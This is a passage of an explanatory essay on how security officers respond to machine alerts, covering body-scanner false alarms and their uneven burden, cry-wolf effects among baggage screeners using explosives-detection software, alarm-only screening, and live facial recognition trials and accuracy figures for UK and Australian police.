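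Sometimes the search finds a weapon. TSA describes how a scanner helped officers at Phoenix airport find a knife inside a passenger's bra; the agency's headline says she had forgotten it was there. An alarm can therefore correctly detect an object without showing whether the passenger meant harm. In TSA's *Officer discovers artfully concealed knife* (2020), Alejandro Lozano-Castaneda, an officer in Los Angeles, recalls screening a man with a bandaged arm and studying his body language and stance to judge whether he seemed aggressive or meant harm. The machine narrows the search to an object, but the officer soon turns back to the person. Agencies choose such stories because they end well, so the stories don't show how many searches find nothing.

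### How often scanners are wrong, and about whom

Germany ran one of the largest public trials. Its federal police tested scanners at Hamburg airport for ten months from September 2010, on more than 800,000 passengers. The interior minister then decided not to introduce them yet because they raised too many false alarms. ProPublica, a non-profit US newsroom, reported in 2011 that the German false alarm rate was 54%, meaning about every second passenger had at least a partial pat-down that found nothing. It named folds in clothing, buttons and sweat as causes, and reported that France had also decided against the machines because of false alarms.

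At this rate, an alarm provides almost no information. Even if the scanner detected every weapon, an alarm would less than double the probability that a passenger has one. An officer who learned from experience would conclude that the box on the screen means nothing, which is how the cry-wolf effect begins.

The figure is for machines from 2010 and 2011, and German airports have since adopted scanners. US rates, which GAO withheld, may be much lower. In guidance archived in 2013, TSA told travellers that "the vast majority of passengers" would not receive a pat-down. That could not have been true if every passenger had gone through a scanner that flagged half of them. The US software may have been better, or many passengers may still have gone through metal detectors.

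Some causes of alarms on the early machines still affect newer ones. DiMella (2025) reports in *TSA reveals the surprising reason people might set off security alarms* that sweat can be a trigger, and describes a traveller whom scanners at two airports flagged at the crotch. Sweat can do this because water reflects millimetre waves much as skin does, so damp cloth reflects waves that dry cloth would let through. A second scan is a weak check on the first because an alarm caused by a person's body or clothes is likely to recur.

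An average false alarm rate doesn't show whether the same people are searched repeatedly. A rate of 5% could mean that every passenger has a one-in-twenty chance of a pat-down on each trip, or that one passenger in twenty gets a pat-down on every trip and the others never do. The first is a minor nuisance shared by everyone, while the second falls entirely on the same people, including those with artificial limbs, medical devices under their clothes or hair that the software flags as an anomaly.

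Transgender passengers had particular difficulty with the US scanners because an officer had to look at each passenger and press a button for male or female before the scan. The software then compared the body with the pattern for that sex. A transgender woman could trigger an alarm at the groin if the officer entered her as female, or at the chest if the officer entered her as male. The machine applied its patterns even-handedly, but its result depended on the officer's quick judgement, and passengers whose bodies did not match that judgement got a pat-down. ProPublica found in 2019 that about 5% of the civil rights complaints to TSA over some three years concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up around 1% of the population by common estimates. The gap is large, although complaints are a poor measure of how often something happens.

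In March 2022 TSA announced that it would replace this software with a version that needs no gender setting, which it expected to reduce false alarms and pat-downs. The change affects only what the machine compares, and sex still determines who searches a passenger after an alarm. TSA tightened that policy in February 2025, when it instructed staff to base pat-downs on biological sex and barred transgender officers from performing them. Transgender passengers may therefore set off fewer alarms than before but find each one harder to resolve.

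Black women have complained for years about searches of their hair. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the scanners were prone to false alarms on thick hair and on styles such as braids and twists. Even an unbiased officer who follows the rules exactly will therefore search more Black women than white women. Many of the women assumed that officers were singling them out, and some officers may have been. In 2018, TSA asked manufacturers for ways to improve the screening of hair and headwear to comply with civil rights law.

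How much more is unknown. GAO reported in November 2022 that TSA did not collect data on which passengers it referred for additional screening, and so could not tell whether its practices led to discrimination. It recommended that the agency collect and assess the data. Orly's missing records left the same gap in 1998, but TSA's is national. Linhardt expected criticism to make the system fairer over time, and the removal of the gender button supports him. But it came after about a decade of complaints, and without figures, people had to rely on their own experience.

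These cases also show that measuring everyone in the same way doesn't make a machine fair, because one threshold applied to different bodies will flag some groups more than others. After the machine determines who gets stopped, officers have a large say in what the stop is like. They can resolve an alarm on braids with a quick look, or make the stop worse with a long search in front of the queue.

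### Reading people instead of signals

Officers also form suspicions without an alarm, and researchers have compared these suspicions with alarms. In *Gut Feelings and Algorithms*, Kühne and Paul (2024) studied border police, checkpoint screeners and researchers who try to automate the detection of harmful intentions. They made 17 observations at three German airports and one laboratory, each lasting from half a day to two weeks. They also recorded 37 interviews and held 105 informal conversations.

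One episode concerns an X-ray image, but the reasoning would be the same at a body scanner. A screener called Dana saw a small square object with several components and "didn't like it at all". She was inclined to press the red button, the highest level of alarm, which would have closed the area. She said nothing was missing, meaning that the object had everything a bomb needs. Her manager felt that something was missing but could not say what. He asked the passenger, who said it was an e-cigarette, and he immediately found this plausible.

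Two experienced people drew opposite conclusions from the same picture, and the manager settled the matter with a question. This method was quick and friendly, and it spared many passengers an evacuation. But it relied on a plausible answer, which a careful attacker would have prepared. Kühne and Paul often observed such plausibility checks and link them to the screeners' role as both guards and service staff who should give travellers a pleasant experience.

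Both police and screeners relied on what the study calls baselining. They learned what was usual at a given time and place and noticed departures from it, often as a "gut feeling" they couldn't put into words. Screeners mentioned strong agitation, inappropriately loud behaviour and calm that was too obvious. Passengers can therefore arouse suspicion by being nervous or by being too calm. The second case resembles the French official's suitcase with nothing odd in it. One screener said you have to discard "how you were drilled" because experience so often contradicted the training.

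Research gives little support to these cues. Kühne and Paul quote a 2020 review in which Vincent Denault and colleagues wrote that no nonverbal behaviours indicate deception. A gut feeling about a person is also harder to correct than an alarm. A pat-down can usually show that an alarm on someone's hip was false. But if an officer wrongly suspects a man because he seems nervous, finding no weapon on him doesn't rule out other wrongdoing, and the officer may go on believing that he was up to something.

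Kühne and Paul nonetheless reject the conclusion that machines are fairer. They say the e-cigarette episode refutes Linhardt's thesis that control through technology is democratic, but the episode doesn't show that. Linhardt also left interpretation to the officer, and one disagreement over an image cannot show whether people or machines distribute suspicion more evenly. Their stronger argument is that machines are also built around somebody's idea of what is normal. The male and female buttons on the US scanners are better evidence for this than anything that happened at the German checkpoint.

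In the laboratory part of the study, researchers who want software to recognise deceit from faces or movements first have to label recordings by hand. One of them described the labels as a compromise between accuracy, time and money. In theory, he said, a group of people should be able to reach an objective truth. In Germany these systems have been used only in laboratories and field trials, so officers at the checkpoint still judge for themselves whether someone's face or movements suggest deceit.

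## Baggage alarms: when screeners believe the machine and when they clear it

A baggage screener can check an alarm by looking at an X-ray of the object, whereas an officer whose body scanner marks a passenger's hip has to ask or touch to find out what is there. Explosives-detection software for cabin baggage draws a red frame around any part of the image that might contain explosive. Many machines show the bag from two angles about 90 degrees apart, so the screener can study the framed object in both views before deciding whether it is a bomb or something harmless, such as a piece of cheese.

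Screeners can identify a complete bomb much more easily than a bare block of explosive. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and screeners learn in training to recognise these parts. A bare block has only the charge, which often looks like any other lump of organic material in an X-ray. It is still dangerous, because someone could carry it through the checkpoint and add the other parts afterwards.

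### Clear it on screen or send it to search

Airports can let the screener decide what to do about an alarm or make the response automatic. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener studies the framed area and either clears the bag or sends it to a second officer, who tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. Under automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to the second officer, whatever the screener thinks of the image, but the second officer still decides how thoroughly to search.

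CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre that studies airport screeners, reports that most countries use automated decision, in which every bag the machine flags is searched by hand. Others keep on-screen resolution, in which a screener checks the image and can clear the alarm, because of false alarms. The multi-view machines of the time flagged between 6 and 20% of harmless bags, and searching every fifth bag by hand would soon cause long queues.

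The National Academies committee on false alarms noted that in US checked baggage screening, bags the scanner cannot assess go straight to the inspection room, while officers resolve other alarms on screen by following a set protocol. The screener still makes the decision, but the protocol sets out how to reach it. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) evaluated such a protocol in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* and concluded that it could further improve detection when screeners have three-dimensional images.

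### Why screeners dismiss correct alarms

Most experiments on how professional screeners treat these alarms come from one Swiss research group. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, the group tested 122 screeners on simulated cabin bags, some of which contained guns, knives, complete bombs or bare explosives. The screeners resolved the alarms on screen. The group simulated three machines, one representing a policy of using the software on only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

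| Simulated machine | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Share of alarms that were right | Share of alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine of the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Machine with fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Software on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners working with the typical machine ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, so the screeners and the machine together found fewer of these explosives than the machine had flagged by itself. The researchers call this a strong cry-wolf effect.

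The last two columns of the table are very close, but this doesn't prove that screeners learned how often each machine was right and believed it that often. The last column counts every alarm a screener acted on, whether true or false. A screener who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one would also act on 30% of alarms if 30% were true. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look at the true alarms separately.

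Screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so their dismissals weren't random. When they dismissed a true alarm on a bare explosive, they may have stopped trusting the alarms, or they may have examined the object carefully and mistaken it for food. Screeners ignored true alarms most often with the machine that raised the most false ones, which suggests that distrust played a part.

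The effect largely disappeared for complete bombs. Screeners found 79 to 88% of them with each of the three machines, even the one that flagged only 21% of explosives. They were also more confident about these bombs. A screener who can see the detonator and wires does not need to rely on the machine's record.

Dismissing alarms also keeps harmless bags moving, which is what airports want from on-screen resolution. The typical machine raised four times as many false alarms as the other two, but the screeners cleared most of them and sent about the same share of harmless bags to search with all three machines. However, on-screen resolution also lets some explosives through.

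### Compliance and reliance

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, trace the cry-wolf effect to work by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz in 1983. They cite later experiments in many fields where people ignored some alarms, and in extreme cases all of them, after many false ones.

This effect is easy to confuse with people's tendency to miss rare targets, which occurs even without a machine. The National Academies committee warned that a high false alarm rate might make officers less likely to identify a real threat because they come to expect a harmless cause, but the studies it cited were about rare targets. At an airport, threats are rare and most alarms are false, so both effects make screeners more likely to clear the bag. The Swiss experiment could separate them to some extent because it compared different machines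 on the same task.

Joachim Meyer and other researchers distinguished two ways of following a machine. Compliance means acting on its alarms, and reliance means relaxing when it gives none. False alarms weaken compliance. Reliance grows when the machine seldom misses anything, because a screener who never finds a threat it missed has little reason to keep checking. Managers who set a low alarm threshold to catch as many bombs as possible may therefore end up with screeners who doubt the alarms but check less carefully when there is no alarm.

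Huegli and colleagues measured both habits in a 2022 experiment. They tested 100 screeners at an international airport and got usable data from 98. They hid guns, knives and bombs inside laptops and other electrical goods such as kettles. European rules let passengers leave electronics in their bags if the airport's software is good enough, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. One group of screeners saw the devices inside bags and another saw them in separate trays, both with help from the software, while a third saw them in trays without it. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images.

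Screeners dismissed 42% of the software's true alarms when the bombs were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. They also missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Together, these figures give a detection rate of about 54% for trays and 39% for bags, although the software alone had flagged 75%. Even so, screeners who had the software found more of the bombs in trays than those who worked without it.

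Huegli and colleagues blame over-reliance on the software for the unflagged bombs that screeners missed, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Screeners without the software found fewer than 54% of the bombs in trays, so they missed more than 46%. If the unflagged bombs were about as hard to see as the others, over-reliance can explain at most about 14 percentage points of the 60% miss rate. No group without the software screened bags, so the same estimate isn't possible for the 82%.

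Screeners may have had two separate attitudes to the machine, but the change between trays and bags may also have a simpler explanation, that they just cleared more bags when the images were hard. Screeners press the same "OK" button whether they are dismissing a true alarm or overlooking an unflagged bomb. With devices in bags, they pressed it more often for flagged bombs, unflagged bombs and harmless images. They did not clear everything more readily, though, since they found slightly more of the knives in bags than in trays. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology*, guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, notes that clearing a bag can be easier than rejecting it, and warns that people tend to accept algorithms' recommendations and become complacent. In these experiments, the warning about complacency fits bags without an alarm much better than bags with one.

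### When the frame is in the wrong place

Software can also mislead a screener who has no opinion of it, by drawing a frame around a harmless object when a knife is elsewhere in the bag. Researchers call this a miscue. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 bags, with up to 15 seconds per image. Bombs appeared in 12% of the bags, guns in 6% and knives in 6%.

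The simulated software looked only for explosives. It flagged 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, and the three groups of screeners differed only in where these wrong alarms fell:

- In the false-alarm group, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- In the miscue group, all 32 were on bags with a gun or a knife, but the frame was around something else.
- In the mixed group, 16 were on harmless bags and 16 were miscues.

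Both groups with miscues missed more knives than the false-alarm group, by about eight percentage points. The effect was weaker for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The mixed group found fewer guns than the false-alarm group, but the miscue group did not differ reliably from it. Screeners in all three groups spent about the same time on the images, so the extra misses did not come from rushing.

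The mixed group did no better on knives than the miscue group, although it had half as many miscues. The researchers suggest that the miscue group worked out that, in its images, a frame around a harmless object always meant a gun or a knife elsewhere in the bag. Such a frame almost never means this at an airport, so the mixed group's results are probably a better guide to real work.

Eye tracking suggests that a misplaced frame does harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the image. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faulty bars in images from a simulated chocolate factory. When the software highlighted an intact area, people spent less time searching elsewhere and looked at the real fault less often, though individuals varied a great deal. Müller and colleagues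 also describe a radiology experiment in which possible tumours were marked with full or broken circles. Full circles helped readers find the tumours inside them better, but readers missed more of the tumours outside. A conspicuous red frame may help and harm baggage screeners in the same way.

Training and better images seem to reduce the harm from miscues. In a 2005 experiment that Huegli and colleagues describe, students looked for knives in grey X-ray images and missed most of them when the frame was in the wrong place. The professionals in 2025 had colour images and missed far fewer. But the researchers expect miscues to do more harm at a real checkpoint, where threats are rarer than in the experiment.

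The 2025 experiment showed no sign of a cry-wolf effect for bombs. Screeners detected between 90 and 93% of them, while the software alone detected 75%. Even if screeners caught every bomb the software missed, they dismissed at most about 13% of its true alarms. These were complete bombs, with parts that a trained screener can recognise, and 60% of the alarms were correct. The cry-wolf effect was strong in the experiments where the object was hard to identify and most alarms were false, and both conditions hold for bare explosives at a working checkpoint.

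### Experience, trust and graded alarms

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) found that experienced screeners ignored the machine less than beginners did. Thirty certified screeners and 31 students looked for guns and knives in grey X-ray images, half of which contained one. Half the participants had software that raised an alarm for every weapon, though a quarter of its alarms were wrong. They could choose to see no alarms, a warning about the whole bag, or a frame around the suspicious object.

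| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| d′ without software | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| d′ with software | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Compliance: alarms they acted on | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance: bags without an alarm that they cleared | 96% | 88% |

The students detected weapons better with the software, while the screeners' performance barely changed. Yet the screeners agreed with the software more often. The researchers suggest that screeners used it to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide. The screeners may also have agreed more often because they were better at the task, since someone who recognises a gun will agree with a correct alarm even without paying attention to it. Three of the 15 screeners who had the software chose to see no alarms, and the figures for compliance and reliance exclude them.

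Screeners' stated trust in a machine is a poor guide to how they use it. Screeners and students gave the software similar trust ratings, 4.3 and 4.0 out of 7. Among the screeners, these ratings had no clear connection with compliance or reliance. The 2022 experiment with hidden bombs found no connection either. A manager who surveys staff about a new machine would therefore learn little about how many of its alarms they will dismiss.

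Software designers could try to help screeners by showing how certain each result is. Zhou tested this in the simulated subway checks. Students sometimes saw only "Danger" or "Safe", and sometimes also "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The most reliable machine had a d′ of 2.56 on its own. Students using it scored about 11% higher than that with the simple alarms, but only 1.87 with the graded ones, which was worse than the machine alone. For the two less reliable machines, the format made no clear difference, although students with the weakest one wanted the extra detail. Only six students used each machine, so this is weak evidence that graded alarms can lead screeners to second-guess correct results from a good machine.

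### Sending every alarm to search

In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, the Swiss group (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) advised airports to consider automated decision, which takes the decision away from the screener. The later experiments led to similar advice. CASRA proposes that if fewer than half of a machine's alarms are right, managers should either use automated decision or tell screeners clearly to send every flagged bag to search.

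This rule would apply to almost every airport. Even if fake threats and covert tests are included, only 1 to 2% of checkpoint images contain explosives. Suppose 2% do, and a newer CT scanner flags 80% of bags with explosives and 5% of harmless bags. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about 1.6% of harmless bags. In the three experiments above that measured how screeners respond to explosives alarms, explosives appeared in a larger share of images than they do at airports. Screeners at work may therefore dismiss true alarms even more readily than those in the studies.

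In the 2022 results, if every flagged bag had gone to search and the searchers had found every bomb in those bags, detection would have risen from 54% to about 85% for devices in trays, and from 39% to about 80% for devices in bags. All 34 harmless images that the software flagged would also have led to searches, instead of the three or four that the screeners sent on. CASRA cites simulations in which an airport could search about 5% of bags without extra staff, but many of the machines tested so far flag more than that.

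The assumption about the searchers is optimistic. None of these experiments studied what happens at the search table, where the second officer faces the same run of false alarms. An officer who has tested fifty flagged bags and found only food has as much reason to hurry as the screener did. A trace test gives her evidence that the screener lacked, but she still decides where to swab and whether to unpack the bag.

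Searching every flagged bag could also reduce the harm from miscues, since the second officer may find a knife the screener overlooked. But this works only if that officer opens the bag, because a swab for explosives won't reveal a knife. The screener also has to keep checking the images of bags that don't trigger an alarm. In the 2025 experiment, screeners found most of the bombs the software missed.

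### Seeing only the flagged images

When software looked only for explosives, a person had to inspect every image for guns and knives. Newer products look for these as well. The industry calls them automated prohibited items detection systems, and European authorities have recently begun to approve them:

- The Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator approved software from the company SeeTrue after tests at the research organisation TNO, as Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software* reports.
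- In November 2025, Smiths Detection (2025), a maker of X-ray scanners, announced that the German Federal Police's technology centre had certified its software.
- In January 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced the first certification from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), which tests security equipment for its member states.
- Smiths Detection received ECAC certification in April 2026.

The equipment list that ECAC (2026) published in July includes both companies' software at Standard 1. For SeeTrue, it specifies the approved scanners, algorithm version and trays, but gives no detection or false alarm rates. SeeTrue announced that TSA had certified its software and that the software was in place for security at the 2026 football World Cup.

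The approval in April covered both extra alarms and "alarm-only" screening, in which officers see an image only if the software has flagged it (Bielby, 2026, *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*). World Border Congress' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* presents the product as a way for airports to increase throughput.

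Alarm-only screening is nearly the opposite of automated decision, which the Swiss group recommends. Under automated decision, the screener has no say over flagged bags but inspects all the others. In alarm-only screening, she sees and judges only the flagged bags, so she can still dismiss true alarms but cannot catch what the software misses. In the 2025 experiment, that would have limited detection to the 75% of bombs that the software flagged, while screeners who saw every image found at least 90%. Alarm-only screening makes more sense if the software misses very little.

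*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* is the closest thing to a field test. It uses 33,819 airport images, and the decisions that more than 100 inspectors had made about them, to calculate what would have happened if inspectors had seen only the 13,240 images that a detection model flagged. It reports that inspectors and the model together would have caught 96.1% of the contraband, compared with 90.3% for the inspectors alone.

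The study's counts contradict this result. The 96.1% includes 840 bags that the model correctly flagged but the inspectors cleared. Inspectors have the final say on flagged bags in this arrangement, so these bags would have gone through. Without counting them as detections, the detection rate is 7,448 out of 8,627, or 86.3%, which is lower than the inspectors achieved by looking at everything.

Inspectors might make different decisions if they saw only flagged images. In this dataset, 63% of the flagged bags contained contraband, so inspectors would have had less reason to doubt an alarm and more time to examine it. They might also become less alert and rely too heavily on the model, as the researchers warn. A calculation based on past decisions cannot show which would happen.

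The researchers also calculated what would happen if every flagged bag were searched and inspectors looked at the rest, much as the Swiss group recommends. This would have caught 100% of the contraband, but only because the count leaves out anything that both the inspectors and the model missed. It would also have sent 42% of bags to search, compared with 27% when the inspectors worked alone.

Power banks accounted for 82% of the bags that inspectors rejected, and cosmetics, liquids, lighters and lithium batteries for most of the others. Knives, tools, alcohol and other rare items made up 1.6%. The model's results have no category for them, so a knife in an otherwise ordinary bag would probably have reached the gate without anyone seeing the bag's image. The newer European products are meant to recognise weapons, but officers in alarm-only screening would still never see a dangerous object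 that the software wasn't built to find.

Little is known about how many threats get through in real use. In 2023 Changi Airport in Singapore was testing software that interprets cabin-bag images at the boarding gates of Terminal 3. The Star's *Changi Airport trialling AI to improve security screening for carry-on luggage* (2023) reported a forecast that checks could become up to 50% quicker. According to Air Freight News' *Singapore’s Changi Airport tests AI security screening to cut time*, early results showed the software performing as well as screeners or better on some prohibited items. That comparison doesn't show how officers would perform if they saw only the flagged images. Zhou's experiment included such a mode but compared only the students' trust in it, because hiding images made their detection scores hard to compare with the others. An airport could measure the risk of missed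 threats by having officers inspect a random sample of the bags the software had cleared, but real threats are so rare that the airport would have to plant test items in some bags.

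## Face matches: deciding whether to stop a person

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Unlike a bag held for screening, a flagged person keeps walking, so officers have little time to decide whether the match looks right. They can usually confirm it only by stopping the person and checking her identity.

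Fussey and colleagues combined two studies of officers making this decision during the first long-term public trials of the technology. One team spent 35 hours at seven deployments by South Wales Police in 2017 and 2018. The other spent more than 50 hours at six live operations by the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force. The teams found similar problems, which carries some weight because they worked separately and compared results only after collecting most of their data. South Wales Police funded the study of its own trial.

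### From watchlist to street stop

The process starts with a watchlist, a set of photographs with notes such as the warrant or the suspected offence. Officers had wide discretion over whom to include. South Wales Police listed suspects, missing people and people wanted on a warrant. For one operation, it also added people its intelligence units suspected of picking pockets at concerts. London officers in Soho tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour.

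The longest list in the London trial had 2,401 entries. Some officers planning one deployment had wanted to include everyone wanted in the city, more than 23,700 people. Fussey and colleagues thought such a list would probably have failed basic human rights tests. The Metropolitan Police's lists have since grown, reaching about 18,500 entries in October 2026, according to the force's table of every deployment that year, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

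Software finds each face in the camera's view, turns its features into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score measures resemblance, so 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that both pictures show the same person. If a score reaches the threshold, the software alerts the operators, who in the trials were usually two officers in a van.

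The operators adjudicate the match by comparing the pictures and deciding whether it is credible. If they accept it, they radio a description to a street team, who look for the person, stop them and check their identity. The street team relies heavily on clothing, which the face software ignores. In Leicester Square, the camera caught a man's face at the bottom of the picture, so the operators could tell the street team little beyond his ethnicity and hair colour. In Cardiff, officers couldn't understand how a suspect had vanished so quickly, because the picture had cut off the suspect's bicycle.

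A wider view would have helped, but it gives the software more to process. One officer who was used to ordinary CCTV zoomed out so far that the software stopped detecting faces.

### How many matches operators accepted

The busiest test was the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Over four days the software issued 2,632 alerts, and operators judged 78 of them (3%) credible. Many of the watchlist photographs, which police forces in several countries had supplied, were poor. Some came from surveillance operations and showed people squinting, smiling or tilting their heads. South Wales Police later set out to improve all its new custody photographs.

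At the other Welsh events, operators accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%. They accepted none of the five at a Stereophonics concert and all six at a Liam Gallagher concert. These figures don't show how often operators were right to accept an alert, because they don't include the results of identity checks. No one knows how many of the 2,554 alerts that operators dismissed at the final were correct, either.

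The London figures go further, because the researchers could follow each alert through to the check on the street.

| London deployment | Alerts | Accepted by operators | Confirmed by identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
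| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 9 |

The article's text gives slightly different totals, with 26 of 42 alerts accepted. Either way, operators accepted a little over 60% of the alerts, and identity checks confirmed only about a third of the accepted matches. Some of the other 18 may have been correct, since street teams could lose people in the crowd before checking them.

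Adjudication removed some bad matches. Checks confirmed 21% of all alerts and 33% of those that operators accepted. The higher rate is an improvement only if the 16 alerts they dismissed were mostly wrong, which is unknown because nobody stopped those people.

### Raising the threshold

South Wales Police began with the supplier's recommended threshold of 0.55 and had raised it to 0.59 by the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018. The Met stayed at 0.55. When choosing a threshold, both forces considered accuracy and whether they had enough officers on the street to intercept the people the software flagged.

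Two sets of rugby matches allow a rough comparison. Operators accepted 13 of 91 alerts on four dates in autumn 2017, and 22 of 48 on three Six Nations dates. A higher threshold can explain the drop in alerts but not the rise in the number of accepted alerts, since raising a threshold only removes alerts. An upgrade to the algorithm midway through the trial is a likelier cause. Operators may also have become more willing to believe an alert once they saw fewer of them.

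Fussey and colleagues point out that a higher threshold gives operators fewer bad matches to weed out but leaves more of the decision to the software, because nobody looks at the borderline faces that fall below it.

The Met used a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment listed in its 2026 table. Scores depend on the algorithm that produces them, so 0.64 can't be read simply as a stricter version of the old 0.55. Essex Police used a different supplier, Corsight, with a threshold of 55 on that system's scale.

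### What tipped the decision

South Wales Police trained its operators to ignore the similarity scores and concentrate on the pictures. The scores still seemed to influence them, and they often read high ones aloud. In several London cases, a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. The software had already used that score to raise the alert, so an operator who relies on it counts the same evidence twice.

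Some officers also considered the suspected offence. A history of firearms offences is a good reason to act on a doubtful match, because letting the person go could be dangerous, but it is not evidence that two photographs show the same face. South Wales Police colour-coded its watchlist, marking people who might be dangerous in red, and operators at the Champions League final were worried when they couldn't find someone marked red.

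Boredom could make operators more or less likely to act on an alert. At the final, a flood of poor matches left them bored and frustrated. At another Welsh deployment, an operator whose van produced no good alerts, while colleagues elsewhere in the city made arrests, came to trust the system less. This resembles the cry-wolf effect among baggage screeners. In London, almost nothing happened for hours, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that a rare alert then came as a relief and made operators more inclined to act. They saw the boredom and the excitement but didn't measure how much either changed the decisions.

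London officers also expected the system to be right. One told colleagues at a briefing in Stratford that it was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Operators accepted all five alerts on the two Stratford days, but checks confirmed none of them. They first rejected a match on the third day the researchers observed, and rejections became slightly more common after that.

Equipment failures left operators less time to think. During the first Soho deployment, an operator tried to report a match, but his radio and then the mobile tablets failed. He leaned out of the van to try the radio again, then ran after the suspect, who had almost crossed Leicester Square. The differences between the two pictures became clear only afterwards. The face on the watchlist had moles and the passer-by's did not, and their eyes were different colours. In Cardiff, the software sometimes took 90 seconds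 to raise an alert, long enough for someone to walk more than 100 metres.

Short distances had a similar effect. At Stratford, after a day without alerts, the software matched a woman to an entry for serious firearms offences. The street team stood so close to the cameras that she had already passed the officers and gone into a busy shopping centre. They hurried after her, found her and established that she was the wrong person. Standing further away would have given the operators more time to compare the pictures, but the team would have been more likely to lose her in the crowd.

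When two London operators disagreed about a match, they always intervened, but South Wales operators did not. The London practice can greatly increase the number of interventions based on false matches. Suppose each of two operators would wrongly accept 30% of false matches, independently of the other. Then 51% of false matches lead to an intervention if one acceptance is enough, but only 9% do if both operators must agree. The London practice makes it less likely that a wanted person walks away, but a second operator can never prevent a stop, only add one.

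### "Assisted" rather than "automated"

Fussey and colleagues prefer "assisted" to "automated" not only because an operator reviews each alert but also because officers choose the watchlist, the site and the threshold. The software influences officers' decisions without determining them. The researchers compare this with 1960s sociological studies of street policing, which showed that officers decide when and against whom to enforce the law. They accept that "automated" may suit the face checks at passport gates. The Court of Appeal had objected to police discretion over watchlists and locations, and the researchers add that officers also exercise discretion when they judge each match.

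The study concludes that facial recognition both widens and narrows discretion. Officers gain new choices, including whether to stop a stranger none of them would have recognised. But suspicion now starts with a match from the software, and the officer becomes an intermediary who interprets it, often in very little time and with a score and an offence label beside it.

The name is accurate about who makes the decision, but it may overstate how much judgment the decision involves. On the two Stratford days, operators accepted every alert, so the street team would have had the same people to look for if the software had contacted it directly. Officers legally had discretion but in practice deferred to the software. At the Champions League final, by contrast, operators overrode 97% of the alerts. Whether the technology assists or directs officers seems to depend on how many alerts they get and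 how bad the matches look.

The Metropolitan Police's public page *Live Facial Recognition* now calls the technology "a real-time aid to help officers", which is close to the researchers' term.

### Alerts in 2025 and 2026

The Met's alerts have become far more accurate since the trials. South West Londoner, a local news site, used deployment records to report that the share of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The table below compares three recent sets of police figures. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives the alerts and arrests for the year to September 2025. The 2026 totals for London are the sum of the Met's 295 deployments. The Western Australia Police figures come from a five-month trial that finished at the end of October 2026.

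| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were false | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 962 |
| London, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 0.6% | 1,496 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 3.1% | 122 |

Police forces usually publish a much smaller error rate. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts it at 0.0003%, because it divides the false alerts by all the faces scanned. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) shows the same gap in the Australian trial, where nine errors came to 0.00065% of faces but 3.08% of alerts. The rate per face measures how likely a passer-by is to trigger a false alert, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what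 share of alerts are false. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how police calculated the rate.

Face-match alerts avoid the base-rate problem that makes nearly every bomb alarm false. In London in 2026, the software raised about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces and one false alert for every 270,000. Its false alarm rate is far lower than that of baggage scanners, and wanted people are much more common on a London high street than bombs are in luggage.

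The count of false alerts could be somewhat too low. The Met's table divides alerts that officers could not confirm into true and false. Officers recorded about 50 of these in 2026, and the table lists them all as true. Counting them all as false would raise the share of false alerts from 0.6% to about 2.3%, which is still low.

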